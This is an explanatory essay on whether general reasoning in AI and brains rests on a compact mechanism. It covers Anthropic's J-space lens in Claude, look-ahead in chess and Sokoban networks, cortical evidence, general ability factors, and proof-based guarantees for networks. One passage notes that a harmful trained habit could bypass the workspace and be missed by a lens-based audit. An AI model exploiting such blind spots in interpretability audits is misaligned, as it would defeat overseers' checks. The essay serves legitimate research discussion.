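|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
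| Continue the passage | Text in Spanish | Text in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, which includes a French sentence, changes language | Yes | Yes |

Claude needs to know the language for all four tasks, but only the first two depended on the J-space. Similarly, when Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it tracks their length and breaks them in about the right place, yet no numbers appear in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

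The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing its ten strongest directions at every position, except those for words Claude was about to say. At the highest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive, and finding answers in a passage, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

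Nobody designed the J-space, which was already present after Claude's initial training to predict text, before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, in some layers, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space directions as read from or write to ordinary ones.

### Is it a workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of the 25 were related words for the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

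The first draft of the Anthropic paper also contained no evidence of ignition. Gurnee and colleagues later fed Claude mixtures of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, although many systems that must choose between two readings would also switch sharply.

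The transformer's design creates two other differences from the brain. In the brain, signals travel back and forth between regions and can keep a thought active. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, so it can take only a fixed number of steps before it produces each word. Its layers can do some of what loops do in the brain, and it can extend its reasoning by writing words and reading them back. The brain also has separate input processors for sight, hearing and so on, whereas Claude has no obvious counterpart to them.

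The second difference matters more for modularity. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims. The weakest is that Claude has some representations it can report and reason with, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what happens next. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules, as in Baars's theory. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the rest of Claude consists of modules, and Butlin and colleagues think it may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in complexity and interconnectedness.

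The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he argues that the lens measures little more than how strongly an internal state affects what the model will say, so it is unsurprising that the states it finds are reportable and widely used. He also points to early tests of open models, in which the layers did not divide sharply into the three stages seen in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they set the boundary between the workspace and the last layers partly by judgement after seeing the data, and that the change is more gradual in some models.

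Hoel's first objection is a good reason to discount the finding that later layers amplify the J-space, since the lens selects directions with large effects on later layers. The objection explains the table above less well, because the passage's language affects what Claude writes in all four tasks, but the J-space controls only two of them.

Anthropic also invited a review from Neel Nanda, who published it on LessWrong. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* finds strong evidence that models have a working memory for intermediate results, and reports that Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced several findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But Nanda expects the lens to give only a rough picture of that memory. The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries. It also does not show how concepts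 relate, so a reading of "dog", "man" and "bite" would not reveal who bit whom.

Better tools may fix some of this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that a few positions in the texts add mostly noise to the average. Their improved lens sorts activations into groups, computes a Jacobian for each, and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. It shows hidden steps of reasoning more reliably.

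Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables a model stores and finding the algorithms that compute them. The lens finds the variables. It shows that Claude arrives at "spider" before "8", but not how it gets from one to the other.

### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers have looked for search algorithms most closely in networks that play games. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and picks a move in a single pass. It could be choosing moves by applying rules of thumb to the current position or by working out which moves could follow.

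In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should matter before it moves the knight. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. They replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position.

In layer 10, changing the square of the third move, h4 in the example, typically reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. No other square had nearly as much influence, apart from those directly involved in the first move or in the alteration. A simple classifier could also read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the square of that move in a network with random weights. That control addresses the earlier worry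 about finding structure in random networks.

Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela follows one line of play, whereas a search compares several. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reported evidence that Leela considers alternative sequences of moves.

However, this machinery is specialized for chess. Of the network's 360 attention heads (units that pass information between squares), 22 connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. When the researchers blocked the heads for the piece that would make the third move, the odds of the right first move fell sharply in 60% of puzzles. Nobody could give this search a goal outside chess, because its steps are chess moves.

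Even in chess, the look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move Leela would choose at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong, although the look-ahead was working normally. Most of the right moves involved a sacrifice, and later layers increasingly favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations away from this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Wentworth's plan to replace the goal of a model's search would face the same difficulty, since other mechanisms could still override the search.

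### Planning in Sokoban and in verse

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. They found plans in the network's activations, watched them form, and altered them to change its moves. The network's planning method resembles a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two paths meet. The network also played better when given extra time to compute before moving.

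*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) explains much of how the network does this. Some of its activations represent moving in a particular direction from a particular square. Small sets of weights, the kernels of the title, then extend a path from one square to the next. People can follow this procedure, which is encouraging for interpretability. But the network applies it to squares on a grid, and nothing suggests that it could plan a journey or an essay.

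Claude is a better place to look for general planning, because it handles so many subjects. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that an earlier version chose rhymes in advance, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same with the lens. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", "fight" was in the J-space before Claude began the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so Claude was using the planned ending to choose the words before it.

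This is planning in a system with broad abilities, and the plan is in the same J-space as the steps of a sum. But the plan covers only a few words, and the experiment doesn't show whether the process for choosing a rhyme has anything in common with the one for planning a proof or a computer program.

### Thirteen numbers

Another possible sign of a general core is that a tiny change to a model can improve its reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), John Morris and colleagues trained a version of the language model Qwen2.5 that has about 8 billion weights. They rewarded it for correct answers to school mathematics problems and adjusted only 13 numbers, and the model reached 91% accuracy.

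Twenty-six bytes, the length of the phrase "check each step of the sum", is too little to contain a method for solving mathematics problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed, and the training made the model use it more often. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once. Training that raises the rate to 60% would look like a new ability to anyone who allowed only one attempt.

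In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with rewards solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt, but the original models caught up or did better when both had many attempts. Researchers at Nvidia reported the same year, however, that much longer training let a model solve some problems that the original never solved.

A small change that selects existing abilities is weak evidence for a single reasoning algorithm. It might strengthen one general procedure, but it might also make the model write longer solutions, which would help many separate procedures by letting them write down intermediate results. A better test would be to train the 13 numbers on mathematics and test the model on law, medicine and chess. Equal gains in every subject would suggest that something general had improved, though it could still be a habit such as writing out every step.

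### One medium, many procedures

The workspace experiments leave the same question open. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed. This would happen whether one general procedure looks up all three facts or three unrelated circuits each take the country as input. Suppressing the J-space damages many abilities at once, but those abilities could all depend on the J-space and still use different mechanisms.

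The J-space does provide a common format through which very different processes can exchange results, like the shared workspace that H. Clark Barrett proposed. This weakens Fodor's case that general reasoning can't be studied, but researchers see only the results that pass through the J-space. Well-practised skills can bypass it. A harmful habit that training had made automatic could too, so an audit with the lens might miss it.

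Researchers looking for a shared algorithm would have to trace the computation between one reading and the next. They could look for a set of weights that carries out the step from "spider" to "8" and also steps in law, chess and cookery, then remove it while leaving the stored facts and the J-space intact. If reasoning failed in every subject, the model would have the kind of core that the compact-core view requires. Llama uses the same mechanism to add numbers and months, which is a small example of such sharing. The mechanisms that survived in Merullo's curvature experiment, when arithmetic and recall did not, might be shared more broadly, but nobody has shown that they form a single procedure.

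## What brains and ability tests show

People are the best-studied example of general intelligence, and scientists have spent more than a century looking for a single mechanism behind it. Some examine brains, and others examine how scores on different tests vary together.

### One kind of cortex

Most of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has the same six layers of cells. Vernon Mountcastle found that the cells form narrow vertical columns, and in 1978 he proposed that the columns process information in a similar way everywhere. On this view, the motor cortex controls movement only because of its connections, and there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, one of his arguments was that small samples of cortex each contained about 110 neurons, whichever region they came from.

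Equal counts are weak evidence, since two circuit boards can have the same number of components and do different jobs. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out that Mountcastle wrote only that processing was similar in all regions, and that the author Jeff Hawkins later turned this into a claim about a common algorithm. Mountcastle's 1997 review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, allowed that columns in different large areas may differ in their cells, connections and way of processing. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning*, which builds on his proposal, acknowledges that the proposal is still controversial, partly because nobody has worked out what a column computes.

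Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested the idea on ferrets. When the animals were one day old, the researchers destroyed one of the places where nerve fibres from the eyes normally end and cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals as it developed.

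In normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to lines at one particular angle. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) found that cells in the rewired auditory cortex were just as selective for angle. Neighbouring cells also tended to prefer similar angles, as they do in visual cortex, but the arrangement was less orderly. The rewired cortex had about 1.1 "pinwheels" (points with all the preferred angles arranged around them) per square millimetre, compared with about 4.5 in normal visual cortex.

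Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how researchers tested what the ferrets experienced. The researchers rewired only one half of the brain and taught the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light that reached the normal half. They then showed a light to the rewired half. If it had seemed like a sound, the ferrets should have gone to the sound side, but they went to the light side. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though they saw less detail than normal ferrets.

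Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, add that destroying the rewired auditory cortex removed most of the ferrets' ability to detect these lights but left their response to sounds intact, so the animals were using that cortex to see. But detecting a light doesn't require cells that prefer particular angles, and the test gives no evidence that the ferrets used them. Makin and Krakauer think the areas that first receive sights and sounds already perform similar operations on whatever reaches them, so the auditory cortex did not learn a new kind of computation.

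The ferret experiments therefore support the idea that early sensory areas share a common method of processing. They are weaker evidence for a common method in abstract thought, because no experiment has shown that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, could learn to see. They also concern how cortex develops rather than how an adult brain reasons.

### Ten operations in place of one

In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) propose that the cortex uses a diverse set of basic computations rather than a single algorithm, and that different regions combine these computations in different ways. Sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns, motor areas in putting actions in order, and the prefrontal cortex in working memory and variable binding. Variable binding means temporarily linking a role to whatever fills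 it, so "dog" can be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next.

Their evidence includes differences in anatomy between regions of the cortex. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps that receive signals, as neurons in the first visual areas. Local connections in the motor cortex run mainly from the upper layers to the lower ones, whereas sensory areas also have strong upward connections. The types of inhibitory cell differ too. But *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* found that the cell subtypes in one region of the cortex were generally present in the others, in different proportions. Regions with the same cell subtypes could run one algorithm with different settings, or several algorithms.

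Marcus and colleagues call their list of computations a preliminary guess. They describe four quite different ways the brain might perform just one of these, variable binding, and they were still looking for experiments that could distinguish them.

Their list has only ten entries, which is enough to contradict the idea of a single cortical algorithm but far fewer than thousands of narrow heuristics. A person could learn ten operations in a term. If general intelligence consisted of ten reusable operations, researchers might understand it almost as easily as if it consisted of one, provided the ways the brain combines them can also be described briefly.

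### Regions for faces, language and hard problems

Some regions of the adult brain do specialised work. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun reported that a small region on the underside of the brain responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. When doctors later passed a weak current through this region in a patient awaiting epilepsy surgery, he said the face of the doctor in front of him had turned into somebody else's. Kanwisher and others have found similar regions for places and bodies.

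Language also has its own brain regions. Evelina Fedorenko's group locates them by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of made-up words, then looking for the areas that respond more to the sentences. These areas also respond to speech, but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. Language and reasoning can be impaired separately. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do sums, solve logical puzzles and play chess. Others speak fluently and grammatically despite severe difficulties with reasoning. In 2024 Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought does not depend on it.

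Some brain regions also seem to be general-purpose. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calls them the multiple-demand network. They lie mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, and they become more active when almost any task gets harder, including arithmetic, remembering positions on a grid and ignoring a misleading word. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan, Fedorenko and a colleague studied people with brain injuries. People with more damage to this network had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language regions did not predict this loss.

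This counts against Fodor's prediction that neuroscientists would find no dedicated brain areas for general thought. It doesn't refute his pessimism, because we can know where a process happens without knowing how it works. Duncan suggests that the network splits a problem into parts and directs attention to each in turn, much as Wentworth expects a general-purpose search to set subgoals. But a region that is active in every hard task could instead be supplying something all those tasks need. Electricity plays that role in an office, where use rises with every kind of work and a power cut stops all of it.

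### Decisions across the whole brain

Studies of single regions can exaggerate specialisation, because researchers usually record where they expect to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, avoided this by placing electrodes on a grid across the mouse brain. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and recorded from 279 brain areas.

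A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn. The patch was sometimes faint or invisible. But for dozens of trials at a time it was four times as likely to be on one side as the other, so a mouse that had noticed this could make a good guess.

In the first tenth of a second after the patch appeared, only 0.5% of neurons reflected which side it was on. In the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% reflected the mouse's coming choice. These neurons were in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and the signals were often stronger in the deeper regions than in the cortex. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared at almost the same time in the thalamus and the cortex. Signals related to the reward, or to licking it up, were nearly everywhere,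 and the researchers could estimate the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of 201 regions.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that no small set of regions handles this behaviour alone, but their recordings can't show what each region contributes. Some of the activity could be preparation for the movement or a copy of a decision made elsewhere. When researchers in earlier studies silenced regions that carried such signals, the animals' behaviour sometimes hardly changed.

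The map is encouraging for someone trying to understand a decision, because few neurons seem to be involved. But they are spread over the whole brain, so nobody can find them by studying one region at a time. A module can be a group of connected cells that aren't all in one place. The six neurons that make Llama follow "an" with a vowel are a small parallel, since each is in a different layer.

### Language units in language models

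In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied Fedorenko's test for language regions to language models. They gave each model sentences and lists of made-up words, and selected the units (single numbers among the activations) that differed most between the two. When they switched these units off, the models got much worse at language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did far less harm. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language regions better than random ones did. Using similar tests for reasoning and social understanding, the researchers found specialised units in some models but not in others.

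The parallel with the brain is loose, because a person without language can show what they know by moving a chess piece, whereas a language model receives every problem and gives every answer as text. Damage to its language units could ruin its chess even if whatever it uses to choose moves stayed intact. The result shows that some units matter a great deal for language, but not that the model's language and thought are separate.

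The method may also fail outside language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) used it on 16 models, with up to 90 billion weights, to look for units for mathematics and for reasoning about other people's beliefs. It then compared the effects of switching off the selected units, random units and the least active units. Losing the least active units sometimes did more damage than losing the selected ones, and losing the mathematics units often hurt performance on the social questions more than losing the social units did. A unit can therefore respond strongly to a subject without the model relying on it to answer questions about that subject.

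### Why test scores go together

Another argument for a general mechanism comes from ability tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found positive correlations between almost all tests of mental ability. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other.

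Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, often called *g*, which is an average of the scores, weighted to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. In human samples it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Spearman thought it might reflect a kind of mental energy used in every task, which would fit the compact-core view well.

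In 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the same pattern can arise without a general mechanism. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small processes, and how well one works in a person is unrelated to how well the others work. Each test draws on 500 of them, chosen at random, and the score is the sum of their contributions.

1. Let each process contribute 1 unit of variance. A test that uses 500 independent processes then has a variance of 500.
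2. A second test also uses half of the processes, so it includes about half of the first test's 500. The two tests share about 250.
3. Only the shared processes make the two scores vary together, so the covariance is 250.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5.

The number of processes makes no difference. If there are *N* of them and each test draws on a share *p*, two tests have about *p*²*N* processes in common out of the *pN* that each one uses:

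correlation = *p*²*N* ÷ *pN* = *p*

Ten tests of this sort would produce a strong general factor. When *n* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the factor accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n* of the variation. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5 ÷ 10, or 55%, which is more than psychologists usually find in people. In Thomson's model, the factor is roughly a measure of how many of a person's processes work well. It would help predict the person's score on an eleventh test, but no single part of the brain would correspond to it.

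Suppose instead that a single general ability contributes half of the variance in every score, and the other half comes from skills that no two tests share. The correlation between any two tests is again 0.5. The two theories predict the same table of correlations, so we can't use the table to determine which is right.

Two newer theories explain the general factor as a result of how abilities combine, not as a mechanism in its own right. In process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, some mental processes are used in many kinds of test and others in only one. The shared processes, such as keeping attention on the task, can act as bottlenecks, so a weakness in one of them lowers scores on many tests. In mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. For example, a child who reads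 well learns more from a science lesson, and knowing more science makes science texts easier to read.

Brain injuries provide evidence about Thomson's model that correlations can't provide. If the processes in the model were scattered evenly through the brain, the same amount of damage should do about the same harm anywhere. Woolgar and colleagues found that damage to the multiple-demand network impaired the ability to solve unfamiliar problems more than damage elsewhere did. This favours a theory in which a limited number of processes matter for many tasks, but it doesn't show whether there is one such process or several.

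### A general factor in AI models

AI models show the same pattern even more strongly. The 2023 study of language models found that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in their scores. The researchers declined to call it artificial general intelligence because their tests covered a narrower range than the tests psychologists give to people. In March 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reported that a general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. All ten benchmarks were closely related to the factor. The paper also describes this as a fault in the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

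The following month, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported that the correlations among eight benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.82. In a set of five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, though this result comes from only 19 models. Removing that factor left two smaller groups, one with competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and the other with school word problems and writing short computer programs. The remaining scores in one group tended to be low where those in the other were high. Some of this opposition arises because subtracting a common factor from only five tests forces some of the remaining correlations below zero.

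In Thomson's model, a correlation of 0.82 would mean that each benchmark draws on about 82% of the processes. This is plausible because nearly all of these benchmarks require a model to read a question in English, recall facts, follow instructions and write an answer in the right form.

The models also differ in ways that would produce a general factor even if every skill were separate. Expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and seats than cheap ones, so a statistician who compared cars would find a general factor of car quality, even though seats and brakes work separately. Similarly, a developer with more money can train a larger model on more and better text, which will raise its scores on almost every test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the steady improvement of models over time, and the correlations stayed positive. That does not rule out this explanation, because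 models released in the same month can still differ enormously in size and training.

A general factor is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores predict one another, but we can infer little from it about how any one model works, because it comes entirely from differences between models. To learn whether two skills share a mechanism, researchers have to change something inside a single model and see whether both skills change.

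### A chip that standard methods could not explain

Changing the inside of a system can mislead researchers too. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. People designed this chip, and engineering students learn how such chips work. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. Its modules are made of smaller modules, down to 3,510 transistors that act as switches.

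Jonas and Kording used an exact simulation of the chip as it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. First they disabled one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of small injuries. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. But 186 transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. These belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that happened to matter for starting one game and not the others, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

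The other methods also found patterns that explained little:

- Some transistors switched more often after pixels of a certain brightness, like brain cells that prefer certain images, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- A method that groups parts by their connections found several "types" of transistor. The chip has only one physical type.
- Activity averaged over small areas had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation.
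- A statistical test of which areas influence which got some links right. In one game it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers, which hold other numbers.
- A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. That did not reveal how the chip processes information.

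The chip is a very favourable test case because it is small, modular and fully understood. If these methods can't find its organisation, their failure to find modules in a brain or a network is weak evidence that there are none. Their positive results also call for caution, because activity that tracks faces or choices may be related to them only indirectly, as the transistors' activity was to brightness. This is why electrical stimulation of the face region is more convincing than scans alone.

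Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their simulated chip that AI researchers have to a model when they can read and alter every weight. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and they could change whatever they liked. Even complete access was not enough for their analyses to explain how the chip worked.

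Access does make better experiments possible, and Jonas and Kording suggest one. They had studied the chip only while it was starting a game, which involves many operations at once. If they had controlled the instructions it was running, they could have made it do nothing but add, and the effects of disabling a transistor would have been much easier to interpret. Researchers isolate addition in this way when they give a language model hundreds of sums. They can also do more than remove parts. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside Claude, they predicted a particular new answer, whereas disabling a transistor in the chip study could only stop a game or leave it running.

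Jonas and Kording also say that a better theory would have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Nanda and colleagues had such a theory for addition modulo 113, a formula they could check. Researchers have no comparable formula for general reasoning. They can test a guess about how it works in a few hours on an open model, but they won't find that guess by reading every weight.

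## How long does a guarantee about a network have to be?

After researchers work out how a network does a task, they still have to turn that knowledge into a guarantee that covers untested inputs. Testing alone can't provide that guarantee. A network that fails on one input in a million will pass 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time. If a network passes a million tests, its failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, provided the tests resemble the inputs it meets later. With a failure rate near that limit, a service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times daily.

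Checking every input would show whether a guarantee holds, but there are usually too many inputs to check, as with Karpathy's name generator, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With 64 possible symbols in each position, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs of length 4 and about 281 trillion of length 8.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use knowledge of how a network works to avoid checking every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

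The models all work in much the same way. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer would, so the largest usually dominates, and the model then copies the number that gets the most attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

This explanation takes a few lines. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies for turning it into proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. Each proof consists of a general argument and a calculation on the model's weights. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations. In the table, *v* is the number of symbols (64), *k* is the number of positions (4), and *d* is the number of entries in the residual stream's list (32).

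| What the proof goes through | Growth of the work | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | *v*ᵏ⁺¹*kd* | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three different numbers at a time | *v*³*k*² | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with an averaging trick | *v*²*k*² + *v*²*d* | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the trick | *v*²*k*² + *v*²*d* | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. Consider the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20. If 12s alone can't change the answer from 50, and 31s alone can't either, then a mixture of the two can't. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The proved accuracy falls because, when one of these simpler sequences fails, the proof has to count every mixture that includes it as a failure, even if the model gets some of them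 right.

The shorter proofs save work by assuming the worst about some parts of the model separately. Suppose one part gives the right answer a lead of 10 points when the last number is large and 2 when it is small, while another part adds 1 point when it is large and 9 when it is small. The real lead is always 11, but adding the two worst cases gives 3. The averaging trick takes the second part's average contribution for each last number and adds it to the first part's contribution before finding the worst case, which here gives the full 11. The trick works when researchers know which inputs a part mostly depends on.

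Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding, which they measured by counting the numbers a proof leaves unexplained. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a proof that treats the model as a table of a billion unexplained entries has to calculate the whole table. Their comparison of proofs of equal length is better evidence. Some of these proofs replaced the model's attention scores with a single pattern that depends only on how large a number is. The closer a model came to that pattern, the higher the accuracy they could prove. They also failed to shorten the calculation for the copying step, which they understood less well.

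A guarantee about a network can require a long proof even if the network's algorithm fits in two sentences, because the weights follow the algorithm only approximately. Anyone who found a short algorithm at the core of a language model would face the same problem.

### Small errors that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified the product of these matrices, the error was small. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. The real errors didn't combine this way, but the researchers could show this only by multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors stay small.

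Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a successor to their paper, limits the error after each layer as follows:

error after the layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.001, the limit on the error is about 1 after ten layers and about a million after thirty, even though the actual error might never exceed 0.01.

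Researchers had to write the earlier proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a general procedure for building a proof from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features for many layers. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the procedure produced meaningful limits for single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

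Interactions between features cause part of the error. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, and counts the influence of all the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total influence on a typical neuron. Penalizing the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the error of the rebuilt activations, and to 80% with a 20% increase. The required length of a proof therefore depends partly on how researchers divide the model into features.

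### Worst cases and trained networks

Finding a circuit may itself take too long. In *The computational complexity of circuit discovery for inner interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how the computation needed to find one grows with the size of the network. A network with 300 neurons contains about 10⁹⁰ possible circuits, which is too many to try, so the researchers asked whether any other method could be fast.

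Many versions of the search for circuits in a neural network have been proved NP-hard, including some where the goal is to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output. A fast method that worked on every network would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and it can exist only if P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but the question is still open.

Many of these searches stay hard even when the circuit is small, under a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, it means that the time needed to find *k* people in a crowd who all know each other grows as a power of the crowd's size, and that this power keeps rising with *k*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies this assumption, supported it until OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The assumption could still be true, and the results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.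 NP-hard problems also remain hard in practice. An algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps would be fast enough to refute the hypothesis, but for *n* = 10,000 it would need about 10³⁰ steps.

Less ambitious searches can be fast. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham gave a method for finding a working circuit with at least one indispensable part. It takes only about 20 checks for a network with a million parts, but the circuit could include nearly the whole network. Making sure that each part is indispensable can take up to about a trillion checks, by the formula in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026). Even then, the circuit may contain two parts that cancel each other out, so that removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not.

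Hadad and colleagues also used software to prove that circuits match image-recognition networks on every input within a small distance of chosen images. They connected the circuit and the full network to the same input, and the software calculated a limit on how far the two outputs could differ. Circuits found by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image. The proofs rule this out for the new circuits, but only near the chosen images.

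Hardness results concern the worst case. A person could build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input solves a certain logic puzzle. Verifying that this network never outputs 1 means showing that the puzzle has no solution. Training is unlikely to produce such a network, so a verification method could fail on networks built this way and still work on every model that companies train.

But trained networks aren't necessarily easy to analyze. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes an attempt to list every circuit that worked in tiny networks trained to compute simple logical functions of two inputs. There were so many candidates that the researchers skipped those that kept 70% or more of the network.

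### Estimates instead of proofs

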